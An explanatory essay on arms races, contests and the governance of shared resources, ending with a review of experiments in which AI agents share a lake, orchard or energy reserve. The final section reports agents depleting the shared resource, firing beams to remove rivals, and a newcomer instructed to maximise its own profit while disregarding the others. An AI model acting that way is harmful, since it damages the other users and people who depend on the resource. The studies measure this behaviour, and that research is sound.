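### Richardson's arms race

Rivals in a contest stop spending when another dollar is no longer worth it. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist, modelled arms races between nations that do not make this calculation. He said his equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think.

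Let x and y be two nations' levels of arms. In each period, x changes by ky − ax + g, and y changes by lx − by + h. The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each nation responds to the other's arms. The own-cost terms a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each nation back. The grievance terms g and h represent hostility or ambition that would lead each nation to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

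Arms settle at a stable level if ab is greater than kl, meaning the two nations' restraint outweighs their reactions. The first nation's level is then (bg + kh)/(ab − kl), and the second's is (ah + lg)/(ab − kl). If the nations are alike, both levels simplify to g/(a − k).

Suppose the own-cost and grievance terms are all 1. If neither nation reacted to the other, each would hold one unit of arms. With reaction terms of 0.8, each holds 5 units, so four-fifths of its arms exist only because of the other's. With reaction terms of 0.9, each holds 10 units, so a slightly stronger reaction makes both nations pay for twice as many weapons without giving either an advantage. With reaction terms of 1.1, no equilibrium has positive levels of arms, and both nations' arms grow without end.

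One nation that reacts strongly to its neighbour's arms does not necessarily cause a runaway race. If its reaction term is 1.1 and its neighbour's is 0.8, their product is 0.88. Because this is below 1, the arms race stops, but only after the first nation has built up 17.5 units and the second 15.

Two nations with the same attitudes can also end up in either peace or an arms race, depending on how many weapons they start with. Suppose both reaction terms are 1.1 but each nation has some goodwill towards the other, represented by a grievance term of −1. They disarm completely if both begin with fewer than 10 units of arms, but their arms grow without end if both begin with more than 10.

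No nation can arm without end. Richardson's own-cost term rises in proportion to the level of arms, but a real treasury runs out of money, and taxpayers object more strongly as the burden grows. An unstable result is best read as a prediction that arms will rise until something outside the equations stops them, such as bankruptcy, a treaty or a war. The equations also take the reaction terms as given, so they don't explain why one pair of neighbours reacts more strongly than another.

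### Attack, defence and the security dilemma

In his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", Jervis described four situations, which depend on the balance between attack and defence and on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive weapons look alike** | The most dangerous case. States that want only safety still threaten each other, and each may gain by striking first. | The security dilemma remains, but a state can protect itself without making its neighbour much less safe. |
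| **States can tell them apart** | States that want only safety can show it by their choice of weapons, but an aggressor still has good prospects. | The safest case. States can buy protection that threatens nobody, and an attack is likely to fail. |

One way Jervis measured whether attack or defence has the advantage was to ask how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack. If each state aims to offset the other's forces, this amount is roughly Richardson's reaction term. If 80 cents is enough, the term is about 0.8 and spending levels off. If a state needs $1.10, it can catch up only by outspending its neighbour, which then has to do the same.

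States also react less strongly to a neighbour's weapons when they can tell defensive ones from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so a neighbour that sees one being built has no need to arm in response. A tank division could repel an invasion or start one, so a cautious neighbour prepares for an attack. When states can recognise defensive weapons, a state that buys offensive ones also gives its neighbours early warning.

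States act on what they believe about the balance between attack and defence, and they may be wrong. In 1914 the general staffs of Europe expected attackers to win quickly, and their plans depended on moving first. Trench warfare soon showed that defence was much stronger than they had thought.

The balance is also hard to measure. The political scientist Jack Levy argued in 1984 that scholars had defined it in so many ways that it was of little use for explaining wars. It is often unclear whether an individual weapon favors attack or defense. A missile shield protects a country's cities, but it also makes attacking safer for that country by blocking some of the retaliation. The four situations are therefore better for comparing technologies than for predicting wars.

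### Red Queen dynamics

Evolving populations can race each other without planning to. Van Valen found evidence for constant extinction risk by counting how many members of a group, such as the genera in a family of mammals, had survived to each age. When he plotted the counts on a logarithmic scale, they fell close to a straight line, which happens when the same fraction dies out in every interval. For example, if 5 per cent of genera disappear every million years, about 600 of 1,000 genera remain after 10 million years and about 360 after 20 million.

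Van Valen explained this by supposing that species compete for a fixed supply of resources, so that one species' gain is always a loss to others. The straight lines are consistent with that but don't prove it, because droughts and volcanic eruptions that killed old and young genera equally often would produce the same pattern without any race.

In a 1979 paper on arms races between and within species, Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that the two sides often have unequal stakes. A rabbit dies if it is caught, but a fox that fails to catch one only misses a meal, so selection for speed acts more strongly on rabbits. Similarly, in Tullock's contest with r = 1, two rivals spend in proportion to what winning is worth to them.

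Animals also use up material on weapons and defences. An animal that grows longer legs or a thicker shell has less left for producing young. A race may therefore stop when further improvement would lose each side as many offspring as it gained. By then both predator and prey may be much faster than their ancestors, yet the predator may catch no more prey than before.

Deng, Fu and colleagues suggest that their result on fragile leads helps to explain such races. On the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, finches with small beaks prospered while soft seeds were plentiful, until a drought gave the advantage to finches with large beaks. Neither type could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. The comparison shows how a changing environment can keep competition going. But the theorem about rivals using up nearly the whole value of the prize does not apply to the finches, because they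 inherit their beaks, whereas the rivals in the model foresee the whole contest and choose how hard to fight.

Adaptation can even drive a population extinct. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams showed in a 1994 model how this could happen when larger individuals win the competition for resources. Each generation is therefore larger than the last, but larger bodies are harder to maintain, so the population shrinks.

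A hypothetical island can support 1,000 beetles without horns, and 100 fewer for every millimetre of average horn length. A beetle whose horns are a millimetre longer than average has 5 per cent fewer offspring because of the resources it uses to grow them. But it also wins more fights over mates, which gives it 1 per cent more offspring for every 100 beetles on the island. At 1,000 beetles the gain is 10 per cent, so horns lengthen and the population falls. At 500 beetles, when horns average 5 millimetres, the gain equals the loss and horns stop lengthening. The competition halves the population but goes no further, because longer horns bring less benefit when there are fewer beetles.

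Now suppose the beetles can't find enough mates once there are fewer than 600 of them. When horns reach 4 millimetres, the population is at that threshold, but longer horns still give a beetle an advantage over its rivals. Horns therefore keep growing, and the population falls below the threshold and dies out. Mats Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen proved in 2001, for a broad class of models in which traits change by small steps, that adaptation can cause extinction only if the population collapses abruptly like this. If numbers decline smoothly towards zero, the pressure to outcompete others fades before the population dies out.

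### When competition is productive

In contests, arms races and Red Queen dynamics, success depends on being ahead of the others, so part of what one side gains from extra effort is a loss to the rest. The three differ in what limits the effort. In a contest, rivals that calculate correctly will on average spend no more than the prize is worth. The nations in Richardson's arms race model have no prize to limit their spending, and natural selection can keep increasing effort until the population dies out.

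Effort in a contest is wasted only if nobody has a use for it. A company that runs a sales competition keeps the extra sales whoever wins the bonus. Deng, Gafni and colleagues count the contestants' total effort as the organiser's gain, so full dissipation, the worst result for the contestants, is the best for the organiser. Even when several organisers compete to attract contestants, there is an equilibrium in which each picks the available rules that extract the most effort. Whoever sets the rules may therefore want a fierce contest, and would have no interest in an agreement among the contestants to reduce their effort.

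Competition can also produce useful information. In a second model by Frankel and Kartik, workers spend part of their earnings proving their ability, and employers use the results to decide how much to invest in each worker. Without the competition, nobody would waste anything, but employers would invest the same amount in everyone. The competition is worthwhile only if workers differ enough in ability. In one case, where workers waste half of the value at stake, the standard deviation of ability has to exceed its average.

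A race may also leave useful inventions behind. Military programmes developed radar to detect enemy aircraft, and air traffic controllers now use it to keep airliners apart. But part of the spending may be wasted. Suppose ten firms each spend 9 million dollars racing for one patent. If they all do the same research, 81 million of the 90 million dollars is wasted. If they try different approaches and publish what they learn, the losers' work may be worth more than it cost. Secrecy makes duplication more likely, and military rivals have strong reasons to keep their research secret. Even when a race produces something valuable, the same engineers might have produced more by working on civilian problems directly.

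## Evidence from people, plants and fisheries

### Laboratory games with a shared resource

In laboratory experiments, people who cannot talk to one another overuse a shared resource at least as much as the one-round model predicts. They do much better when they can talk. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared groups that could make promises nobody enforced, groups that could punish each other but not talk, and groups that could do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives the yields from this line of experiments.

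Eight players each received either 10 or 25 tokens a round. They could put each token in an outside activity, comparable to wage work, where it earned a fixed amount, or in the shared resource, where it could earn more. The return on every token in the shared resource fell as the group put more in. The players kept their winnings, usually 15 to 25 dollars for a session of 60 to 90 minutes.

The group gains the most when it places 36 tokens in the shared resource. In equilibrium each player places 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets 39 per cent of the greatest possible gain over the outside activity, which matches the formula 4n/(n + 1)² for eight users. At 72 tokens the gain is zero, and above 72 the players would do better by placing no tokens in the resource.

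The table shows the average yield as a share of the greatest possible gain. A dash means that Ostrom gives no figure.

| Rules | 10 tokens each | 25 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| No talking, no fines | 34% | 21% |
| One conversation | – | 55% |
| Repeated conversations | 99% | 73% |
| Fines, no talking | – | 37%, or 9% after the cost of fining |
| One conversation, and the experimenter imposes fines | – | 85%, or 67% after the cost of fining |
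| A conversation, and the group votes for fines | – | 93%, or 90% after the cost of fining |

Without talk or fines, groups of players with 10 tokens each came close to the total the model predicted, yet in many sessions no individual chose the equilibrium amount of 8 tokens. Players with 25 tokens did worse, although the model's equilibrium is 8 tokens for them too. One likely reason is that they could make bigger mistakes, since eight players can put at most 80 tokens into the resource when they have 10 each, but 200 when they have 25 each.

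Larger endowments also make agreements harder to keep. If the players agree to place 4.5 tokens each, they reach the best total of 36. A cheat who has 10 tokens can place them all, which raises his gain by 88 per cent and reduces each of the others' by 15 per cent. A cheat who has 25 tokens does best by placing about 20, which raises his gain by 153 per cent and reduces the others' by 43 per cent. Ostrom compares the two settings to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws. More powerful tools can therefore undo an agreement that worked before, even if nobody has become greedier.

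Players with 25 tokens each broke 25 per cent of their agreements after a single conversation and 13 per cent when they could keep talking. They kept the rest even though they chose anonymously and nobody would have known who broke an agreement. Conventional theory predicts that such unenforced promises will have no effect. Conversation seems to have done more than help confused players work out the best total, because when Robert Moir told players the best strategy outright in 1995, it changed their behaviour for only one round. Conversation also let players commit themselves in front of the others and scold the group when the total was too high.

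Fines alone left the group worse off. Players could see what each numbered participant had taken and could pay a fee to fine any of them. They mostly fined the heaviest users, but they also seem to have fined people they suspected of fining them. Overuse fell, but the fees and fines cost the group more than it gained from the reduction, leaving it with 9 per cent of the possible gain instead of 21.

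Groups that discussed the problem and then voted to have fines kept 90 per cent, and players broke only 4 per cent of their agreements. Part of this success may be because groups already inclined to cooperate might vote for fines more readily. The comparison between chosen and imposed fines is therefore weaker than the comparison between groups that could talk and groups that could not, because the experimenters decided which groups could talk.

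These games show that talking can change behaviour when the payoffs stay the same. They are weaker evidence of what people do when their livelihood is at stake, or when a stranger can join at any time. The resource also started afresh every round, so the games can't show depletion.

### Contests in the laboratory and between states

People also overspend in contests. In a 2013 review of laboratory contests, the economist Roman Sheremeta found that participants usually spent more than the equilibrium amount, and in a typical study they exceeded it by more than half. If two rivals for a 100-dollar prize in Tullock's raffle overspend by half, they spend 75 dollars between them instead of 50. Ten rivals who did the same would spend 135 dollars, more than the prize is worth.

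Researchers have offered several explanations. Some people enjoy winning for its own sake and will spend money even in a contest whose prize is worth nothing. Others may miscalculate, care more about beating the other players than about their own earnings, or spend freely because the experimenter gave them the money. Better calculation would correct a mistake, but a contestant that values winning would only use it to pursue victory more efficiently.

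States compete for far higher stakes. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at $2,887 billion, or 2.5 per cent of world economic output. Spending rose for the eleventh year in a row and, after inflation, was 41 per cent higher than in 2016.

We can't tell from these figures how much of the money is wasted without knowing what each state would have spent if its rivals had spent less, and which attacks the spending prevented. In Richardson's model, the same total budget is compatible with reaction terms of 0.8, where rivalry accounts for four-fifths of each nation's arms, and with reaction terms of 0.2, where it accounts for only one-fifth.

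Ukraine spent an estimated 40 per cent of its output on its military in 2025. A planner who weighed both countries' interests would prefer that neither Russia nor Ukraine spent anything on fighting the other, but Ukraine could not have stopped spending alone without risking defeat. Algeria and Morocco seem closer to the neighbours in Richardson's equations, which react to each other's military spending. SIPRI attributes both countries' spending largely to the tensions between them, and in 2025 it rose by 11 per cent in Algeria and 6.6 per cent in Morocco. But both countries might be responding to something else that affects them both.

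A fall in military spending can also be a poor guide to how concerned a country is about its rivals. American spending dropped by 7.5 per cent in 2025, mainly because the United States gave much less financial military assistance to other countries, which SIPRI counts as spending by the donor.

### Plants that share soil

Plants can compete for a resource without foresight or negotiation. In 2001 Mordechai Gersani and colleagues published an experiment in which some soybean plants had soil to themselves and others shared it with a neighbour. Both groups had the same amount of soil and nutrients per plant. The plants that shared grew more root and produced less seed.

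The explanation came from game theory. When a plant grows a root into shared soil, some of the nutrients it takes up would otherwise have gone to its neighbour, so the plant gains more from the root than the pair does. If both plants grow extra roots, they divide the same nutrients and have less material left for seed.

Later researchers doubted that the neighbour had caused the extra growth. *Root tragedy of the commons*, which defends Gersani's design, sets out their objections. When two plants share a ten-litre pot, each can send roots through all ten litres, whereas a plant with its own half can reach only five, so a sharing plant may grow more root because it has more room. It may also be responding to poorer soil, because its neighbour uses up nutrients too. Finally, researchers could not easily separate the tangled roots of two sharing plants, so they weighed them together, which can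 produce a false result if one plant is much bigger than the other.

Removing all of these differences at once is hard. If the sharing pair gets a five-litre pot, each plant can reach the same volume as a plant that has five litres to itself, but each has half the nutrients. In *No neighbour-induced increase in root growth of soybean and sunflower*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) used a mesh divider to control both soil volume and nutrient concentration for each plant. They found no extra root growth in either species.

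This seriously weakens the soybean result, because it concerns the same species. But it may not settle the question, because a mesh fine enough to hold back roots also stops a plant from invading its neighbour's soil, and invasion may be how the competition works. Other species have given mixed results. *Belowground plant competition*, a study of peas, cites a combined analysis of several experiments in which competition between peas probably had no effect on root growth, and says its own findings may apply only to the species it used. It was also too short to measure reproduction. Without seed counts, an experiment can show that plants grow more root, but not that the extra growth leaves them worse off.

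### The record of fisheries

The latest assessment by the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) classes 37.6 per cent of the 2,665 fish stocks it covers worldwide as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Overfished broadly means too small to produce the maximum sustainable yield. The other 62.4 per cent were fished sustainably, down from 64.5 per cent two years earlier.

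That small drop is an imprecise measure of decline because the FAO has changed how it divides fish into stocks. Earlier reports covered about 500 stocks, many of which the FAO has since split up. For example, it now assesses 12 separate stocks of European hake that it used to count as one. *Five takeaways from the FAO's SOFIA Report 2026* (Wyke, 2026), written for the Marine Stewardship Council, which runs a seafood certification scheme, says that the new figures partly reflect these changes in method but also fit the long-term trend.

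Overfishing looks worse when measured by the number of stocks than by the weight of fish landed. By weight, 72.6 per cent of the landings assessed in 2023 came from sustainably fished stocks, because large and productive stocks tend to be better managed. Manuel Barange, the FAO's fisheries director, told Mongabay that lucrative stocks such as tuna attract investment in management, while the cost of managing some low-value stocks would be crippling. So users may let a resource run down because its value wouldn't cover the cost of protecting it.

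The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s. A depleted stock can also give a steady catch, so this doesn't show that the stocks are healthy. UN News (2025) reports that Barange has compared overfishing to withdrawing more than the interest on a bank account. The comparison fits a stock that is still shrinking, but an overfished stock may instead have settled at a low level, where fishers take only the interest on a much smaller deposit.

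Overfishing also costs the industry money. The World Bank (2017) estimated in *The Sunken Billions Revisited* that the world's fisheries had forgone about 83 billion dollars in 2012 compared with the best attainable outcome. As in the Gordon-Schaefer model, the loss comes from having too few fish and running too many boats. The estimate is rough because the model behind it treats all the world's marine fisheries as a single fishery. It also measures forgone economic gains, so it does not show the harm to a coastal village that can no longer catch its own food.

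Fisheries differ widely in how well they have avoided this. Wyke reports that all 15 monitored stocks in Antarctic waters are sustainable, compared with 58 of 127 in the Mediterranean and Black Sea. Among tuna the figure is 91 per cent, even though tuna cross national borders and many countries catch them. Regional organisations that set rules for tuna fishing are probably part of the reason. But places with weak management also tend to have more fishing pressure, so we can't separate their effects using this comparison.

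One remedy is to give each fisher a lasting percentage of the total allowed catch. Resources' *Can Catch Shares Save Fisheries?* explains that regulators usually reset the total each year based on the state of the stock. If the total is 10,000 tonnes, a boat with a 2 per cent share may land 200 tonnes, and its owner gains nothing by racing to sea before the others. The owner also has a reason to support a lower catch now, because the boat may land 300 tonnes if the stock recovers and regulators raise the total to 15,000.

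*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) compared 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. According to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He'll Fish Forever*, fisheries with catch shares were half as likely to have collapsed by 2003 as those without, and the longer a fishery had used them, the better its condition. Costello said that catch shares "actually prevent collapse", but a comparison of this kind can't establish that.

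Governments did not choose at random which fisheries would get catch shares. They may have picked fisheries that were already valuable, well monitored or run by a few cooperative firms, any of which could have protected the stock without catch shares. Researchers can reduce this problem by following the same fishery before and after the change, but the shares usually come with a cap on the total catch and better enforcement. The study is good evidence that these measures help when combined, but weaker evidence that owning a share helps by itself.

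The people who receive shares also gain an advantage over those who don't. A young fisherman who wants to start may have to buy a share from someone who received it free. UC Santa Barbara's *New Study by UCSB, Hawaii Scientists Offers Solution to Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) calls the policy contentious but reports that both fishermen and the oceans have benefited.

### Shared resources that lasted

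Some communities have protected shared resources for centuries without dividing them into private shares. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter with hay they had grown. Neighbours could easily count each household's cows.

Wai Fung Lam made a more systematic comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and others by a government agency. Many of the farmers' systems diverted water with mud, trees and stones, while foreign aid had paid for modern engineering on government systems. Ostrom reports that the farmers' systems were nevertheless in better physical condition, delivered more water and produced more crops, after Lam allowed for differences such as size and terrain. He could not allow for every difference, and villages that already worked well together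 may have been more likely to build a canal.

Ostrom looked for what long-lasting systems had in common. Their particular rules varied a great deal, but she identified eight design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. Users who take more also contribute more, and the rules suit local conditions.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
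4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and answer to those users.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence or with repetition.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In large systems, small groups handle local problems and wider bodies handle problems between groups.

The features that surviving systems share may not explain their survival, since failed systems might have had them too. Ostrom partly answers this by reporting that fragile systems had only some of the features and failed ones very few. But causation may run in both directions. A group that trusts its members can more easily agree on rules, and a group that is running out of water may stop attending meetings and paying its guards.

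### Conditions that protected resources

Five conditions recur in this evidence: there are few users, they can see how much others take, they can communicate, they face graduated sanctions, and they expect to keep dealing with one another. We can ask whether each condition holds for AI systems as well as for farmers, although the evidence is stronger for some conditions than for others.

The case for small groups comes mainly from theory. Shui Yan Tang found no link between the number of users and performance in 37 farmer-run irrigation systems with 7 to 300 members, and Lam found none in Nepali systems with up to 475. In Himalayan forests, Arun Agrawal found that small groups were less able than middle-sized ones to keep up the necessary monitoring. A guard costs roughly the same whether 20 households pay for him or 100. Ostrom therefore suspects that performance improves with size up to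 a point and then declines. These groups knew who their members were, so their success does not show what would happen if newcomers could keep joining.

Users need to see what others take and what condition the resource is in. Herders who shear their sheep regularly get an easy indication of how good the pasture is. Fishermen have no equivalent, and when catches vary a lot from year to year, even scientists struggle to tell overfishing from a run of bad weather. Honest users may then disagree about whether they need to cut back at all.

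The laboratory evidence is strongest for communication. But it worked partly through trust and the discomfort of being scolded in public, and we can't assume that either would affect a program in the same way. Moir's experiment suggests that exchanging information alone might do little.

A small first penalty shows everyone that somebody is watching, without turning a minor lapse into a feud. Repeat offenders pay more. The laboratory fines did harm when players could not discuss them, so punishment probably works only when people have some agreement about what deserves it.

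Whether users share a future matters most when some of them can leave. Local fishermen who expect their grandchildren to work the same bay have a reason to protect it. An industrial fleet can strip the bay and move to another. Ostrom notes that such firms may care more about the profit from a place than about its lasting yield. Two groups can be equally patient in general and still treat the same resource differently, because only one of them depends on it in the long run.

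Even when conditions are favourable, somebody has to do the work of making rules. Ostrom argues that users weigh what they would gain from new rules against the burden of negotiating them, changing their habits and monitoring afterwards. They rarely bother while the resource is plentiful, and if they wait until it is nearly gone, there may be too little left to save. A sudden rise in demand can nearly use up a plentiful resource before users have agreed on any rules.

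A coalition with enough power can adopt limits that favour its own members and leave other users worse off, if the rules for making rules allow it. People outside the group have even less protection. Farmers who agree to share a river fairly among themselves may still leave it dry for the town downstream. In such cases, Ostrom proposes that outside authorities help the groups settle the conflict or take a more active part in governing the resource.

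## Small groups of AI agents sharing a renewable resource

### Agents that learned by trial and error

Researchers can simulate AI agents sharing a resource and add or remove conditions that help people protect shared resources, such as being able to talk or see what others take. The first well-known experiments of this kind used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more.

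In 2017 Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind had two such agents collect apples in a simple video game. Each could fire a beam that removed the other from the game for a while. Firing earned nothing directly, but it left more apples for the shooter. Agents that trained where apples were plentiful mostly left each other alone, while those that trained where apples were scarce learned to fire often.

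Julien Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues published a second game that year, in which apples grew back only near other apples, so a patch stripped bare never recovered. Twelve agents shared the orchard and ruined it as they got better at collecting apples. With more training, they learned to fire at one another, which kept some of them away long enough for apples to grow back, and the total harvest rose again. Where walls made part of the orchard easy to defend, some agents kept it for themselves and harvests became unequal.

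These agents started with no knowledge and had to ruin the orchard many times before they learned anything about it. Language models have been trained on a lot of text about overfishing before they play, so they could in principle limit their harvest from the first round.

### Five fishermen and a lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models hold back when taking from a shared resource. Their simulation, GovSim, gives five copies of one model a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the run ends after 12 months.

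Each agent can catch 10 tons every month, because the 50 tons left in the lake will double to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, the lake has 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, so the agents can't catch 60 tons in the third. The lake recovers from overfishing much more easily than a real fishery does. Even if the agents left only 6 tons, it would be almost full again after four months without fishing.

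Two other versions use the same arithmetic with different stories, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. Piatti and colleagues ran each of fifteen models five times on each version. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 per cent of its runs, followed by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4-turbo at 40 per cent. Eight models never lasted 12 months in any run. Several of these always emptied the resource in the first month, and their agents ended up with an average of 20 units each, when they could have had 120.

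An early collapse can happen without any agent making a mistake, if each expects the others to empty the lake, like the ten fishermen who shared a bay. GovSim doesn't calculate what self-interested players would do, so we can't tell from its results whether the agents reasoned badly or distrusted one another.

Several of the additional tests suggest that weak reasoning was at least part of the problem. Piatti and colleagues asked the models separate questions about the simulation and compared their scores with how many months their groups survived. In one test, a model had to work out the sustainable catch based on what it believed the others would do. The paper's introduction gives a correlation of 0.83 between this skill and survival time. (The results section gives 0.82 as R², the share of the variation in survival that the scores account for, which would mean a correlation of about 0.9.)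 Whether a model chose a sustainable catch when deciding alone predicted survival even better, with an R² of 0.92. But stronger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlations don't show which skill helped the groups survive.

Talking also helped the agents conserve the resource. When Piatti and colleagues removed the discussions for the four models with the best survival rates, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent. More than half of the messages in the normal runs were negotiation, and the agents usually agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one. But the agents don't talk until after the first catch, so discussion can't help a group that empties the lake in that catch.

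A newcomer sometimes disrupted an agreement among the existing users. In another test, four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent, and catches became much less equal. In some runs, the original four talked the newcomer into taking less.

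### Asking what would happen if everyone did it

Piatti and colleagues also tried to improve the agents' choices with universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. They added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. With this warning, groups lasted four months longer on average.

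The stated amount was the sustainable limit, so the sentence also spared the agents from having to calculate it. *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) repeated the experiment with newer small models and found the same improvement, but attributed it mainly to the number. Moral prompts without a number helped less than prompts with one. The agents therefore seem to have needed a usable figure more than a moral principle.

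This differs from what Robert Moir found with people, who changed their behaviour for only one round after he told them the best strategy. One possible reason is that the agents saw the figure every time they chose a catch. Another is that many of the people already understood the problem and overused the resource anyway.

### What the replications found

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) reran the fishing version three times for each setup. The models from the original study passed or failed as they had before. With GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o that was new to the test, the fish stock collapsed in the first month, but it lasted all 12 months when the agents were given the universalization sentence.

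Researchers who ran replications disagree about the original claim that only the largest models can sustain the resource. Curvo and colleagues took their results as support for it, but Silverio et al. found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a recent model small enough to run on a single good computer, could also sustain the resource. Size was probably a stand-in for ability, and newer small models are more capable than older ones.

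Curvo and colleagues replaced the lake with a shared house filling up with rubbish, which the agents had to remove at some loss to themselves. The mathematics stayed the same, but most of the models that had depleted the lake within two months kept the house liveable for all 12 months. Some groups discussed taking turns, which never happened in the fishing version. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this from text about household chores. If so, an agent's restraint in one setting does not reliably predict its restraint in another, even when the incentives are identical.

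Other runs mixed models. Four copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large model that sustained the fish stock when grouped only with its own copies, could still sustain it alongside one GPT-4o-mini that took 20 tons in the first month. The DeepSeek-V3 agents caught less to let the stock recover and persuaded the smaller model to cut back. With two copies of GPT-4o-mini in the group, only one run in three lasted 12 months. With three or four, the fish ran out almost immediately, leaving the agents nothing to negotiate over.

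More recent models do better while there is enough for everyone. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a similar lake, but each agent needed 7 tons a month to survive, from its catch or its savings. Eight newer models each played five runs without the power to make binding rules. With a full-sized lake, 72.5 per cent of the runs lasted 12 months with at least one agent still fishing. The share fell to 20 per cent when the lake shrank until it could barely feed all five agents for the whole run, or could not feed them all.

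The failures also differed from those in the original GovSim. Rehm reports that a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most 1.08 per cent of harvests. When the lake collapsed, it was usually because five moderate catches added up to too much. Some groups caught too little instead. With a full-sized lake, agents running on Mistral Large 3 never took more in total than the lake could replace, yet on average more than three of the five starved.

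### A shared energy reserve

In Rehm's simulation, scarcity also threatened the agents' survival, so its effect is hard to isolate. *Draining the Energy Commons*, published in July 2026, varied scarcity more carefully. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had four copies of one model each manage a household that produces and uses electricity. Every day a household had 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus solar power, which it could store in its own battery or add to a shared reserve. Every night it needed 10 kWh, including 3 kWh for uses it could switch off. A household that stored its whole surplus was 2.75 kWh short each night, and the four together were 11 kWh short.

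Households could request the difference from the reserve. If the requests exceeded what it held, each household received the same fraction of its request and bought the rest from the electricity grid, which the instructions described as expensive. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full. It refilled according to the logistic rule, fastest when half full and not at all when empty. Heavy use and deep discharge reduced its capacity.

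The researchers told each agent to keep its own household supplied for as long as the run lasted. They mentioned that heavy use would reduce the reserve's capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate. The agents could not talk to each other or see what the others had done. Each run lasted 24 rounds, but the agents did not know this.

The four main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve refilled, so that the households' combined need was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most the reserve could regain in a round. Each of the three models played ten runs in each of these conditions and in two further ones, for a total of 180 runs.

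Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured depletion by the reserve gap. For each round, they calculated how far the reserve ended below the level at which it grows fastest, as a fraction of that level, and then averaged these fractions over the run. That level is 30 kWh at full capacity, so a round that ends with 15 kWh counts as 0.5, an empty reserve counts as 1, and 30 kWh or more counts as 0. A run with 12 rounds at 30 kWh and 12 with an empty reserve would have a gap of 0.5.

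| Need compared with peak renewal | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 |

The first two rows are weak evidence of restraint, because in those conditions the households could take all they needed without running the reserve down, and the rules did not let them request more. The rows do show that the instructions alone did not make the agents drain the reserve.

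The households would have had to give up little to preserve the reserve under scarcity. In the scarcest condition, the reserve could regain 9.17 kWh a round, which left the households 1.83 kWh short in total. They could have closed the gap if each had switched off a little under half a kWh of its 3 kWh of flexible use. But the reserve was effectively empty at some point in 29 of the 30 runs, and no group restored it afterwards. The households bought between 93 and 99 per cent of their expensive grid electricity in the second half of the run.

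If all four households stored their own surplus and requested everything else they needed, without trying to save energy, the reserve would run out in round 14 under the experiment's rules, and the gap would be 0.58. Grok's groups emptied it after 14.3 rounds on average, with a gap of 0.576, so they seem to have saved practically nothing while it lasted. GPT's groups were slightly more careful and kept some energy in the reserve until about round 20.

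In the scarcest condition, more reasoning before each decision helped only Gemini, whose gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose from 0.394 to 0.463 and Grok's from 0.576 to 0.581, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### Rational tragedy or short-sighted play

In a standard tragedy of the commons, overuse is rational for each user. Users can also deplete a resource because they are short-sighted, taking so much that even they end up worse off in the long run. Better planning could fix short-sightedness, but when overuse is rational, a better planner might just take its share sooner.

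Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues concluded that their agents were short-sighted. In their benchmark, self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.95 preserved the reserve, but at 0.90 the gaps were 0.356 and 0.582 in the two scarce conditions. The models' results were close to those of households with discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. By this comparison, the agents did worse than patient, self-interested households would. The researchers claim only that the reserve declined as if the models had such a discount factor, not that the models contain one.

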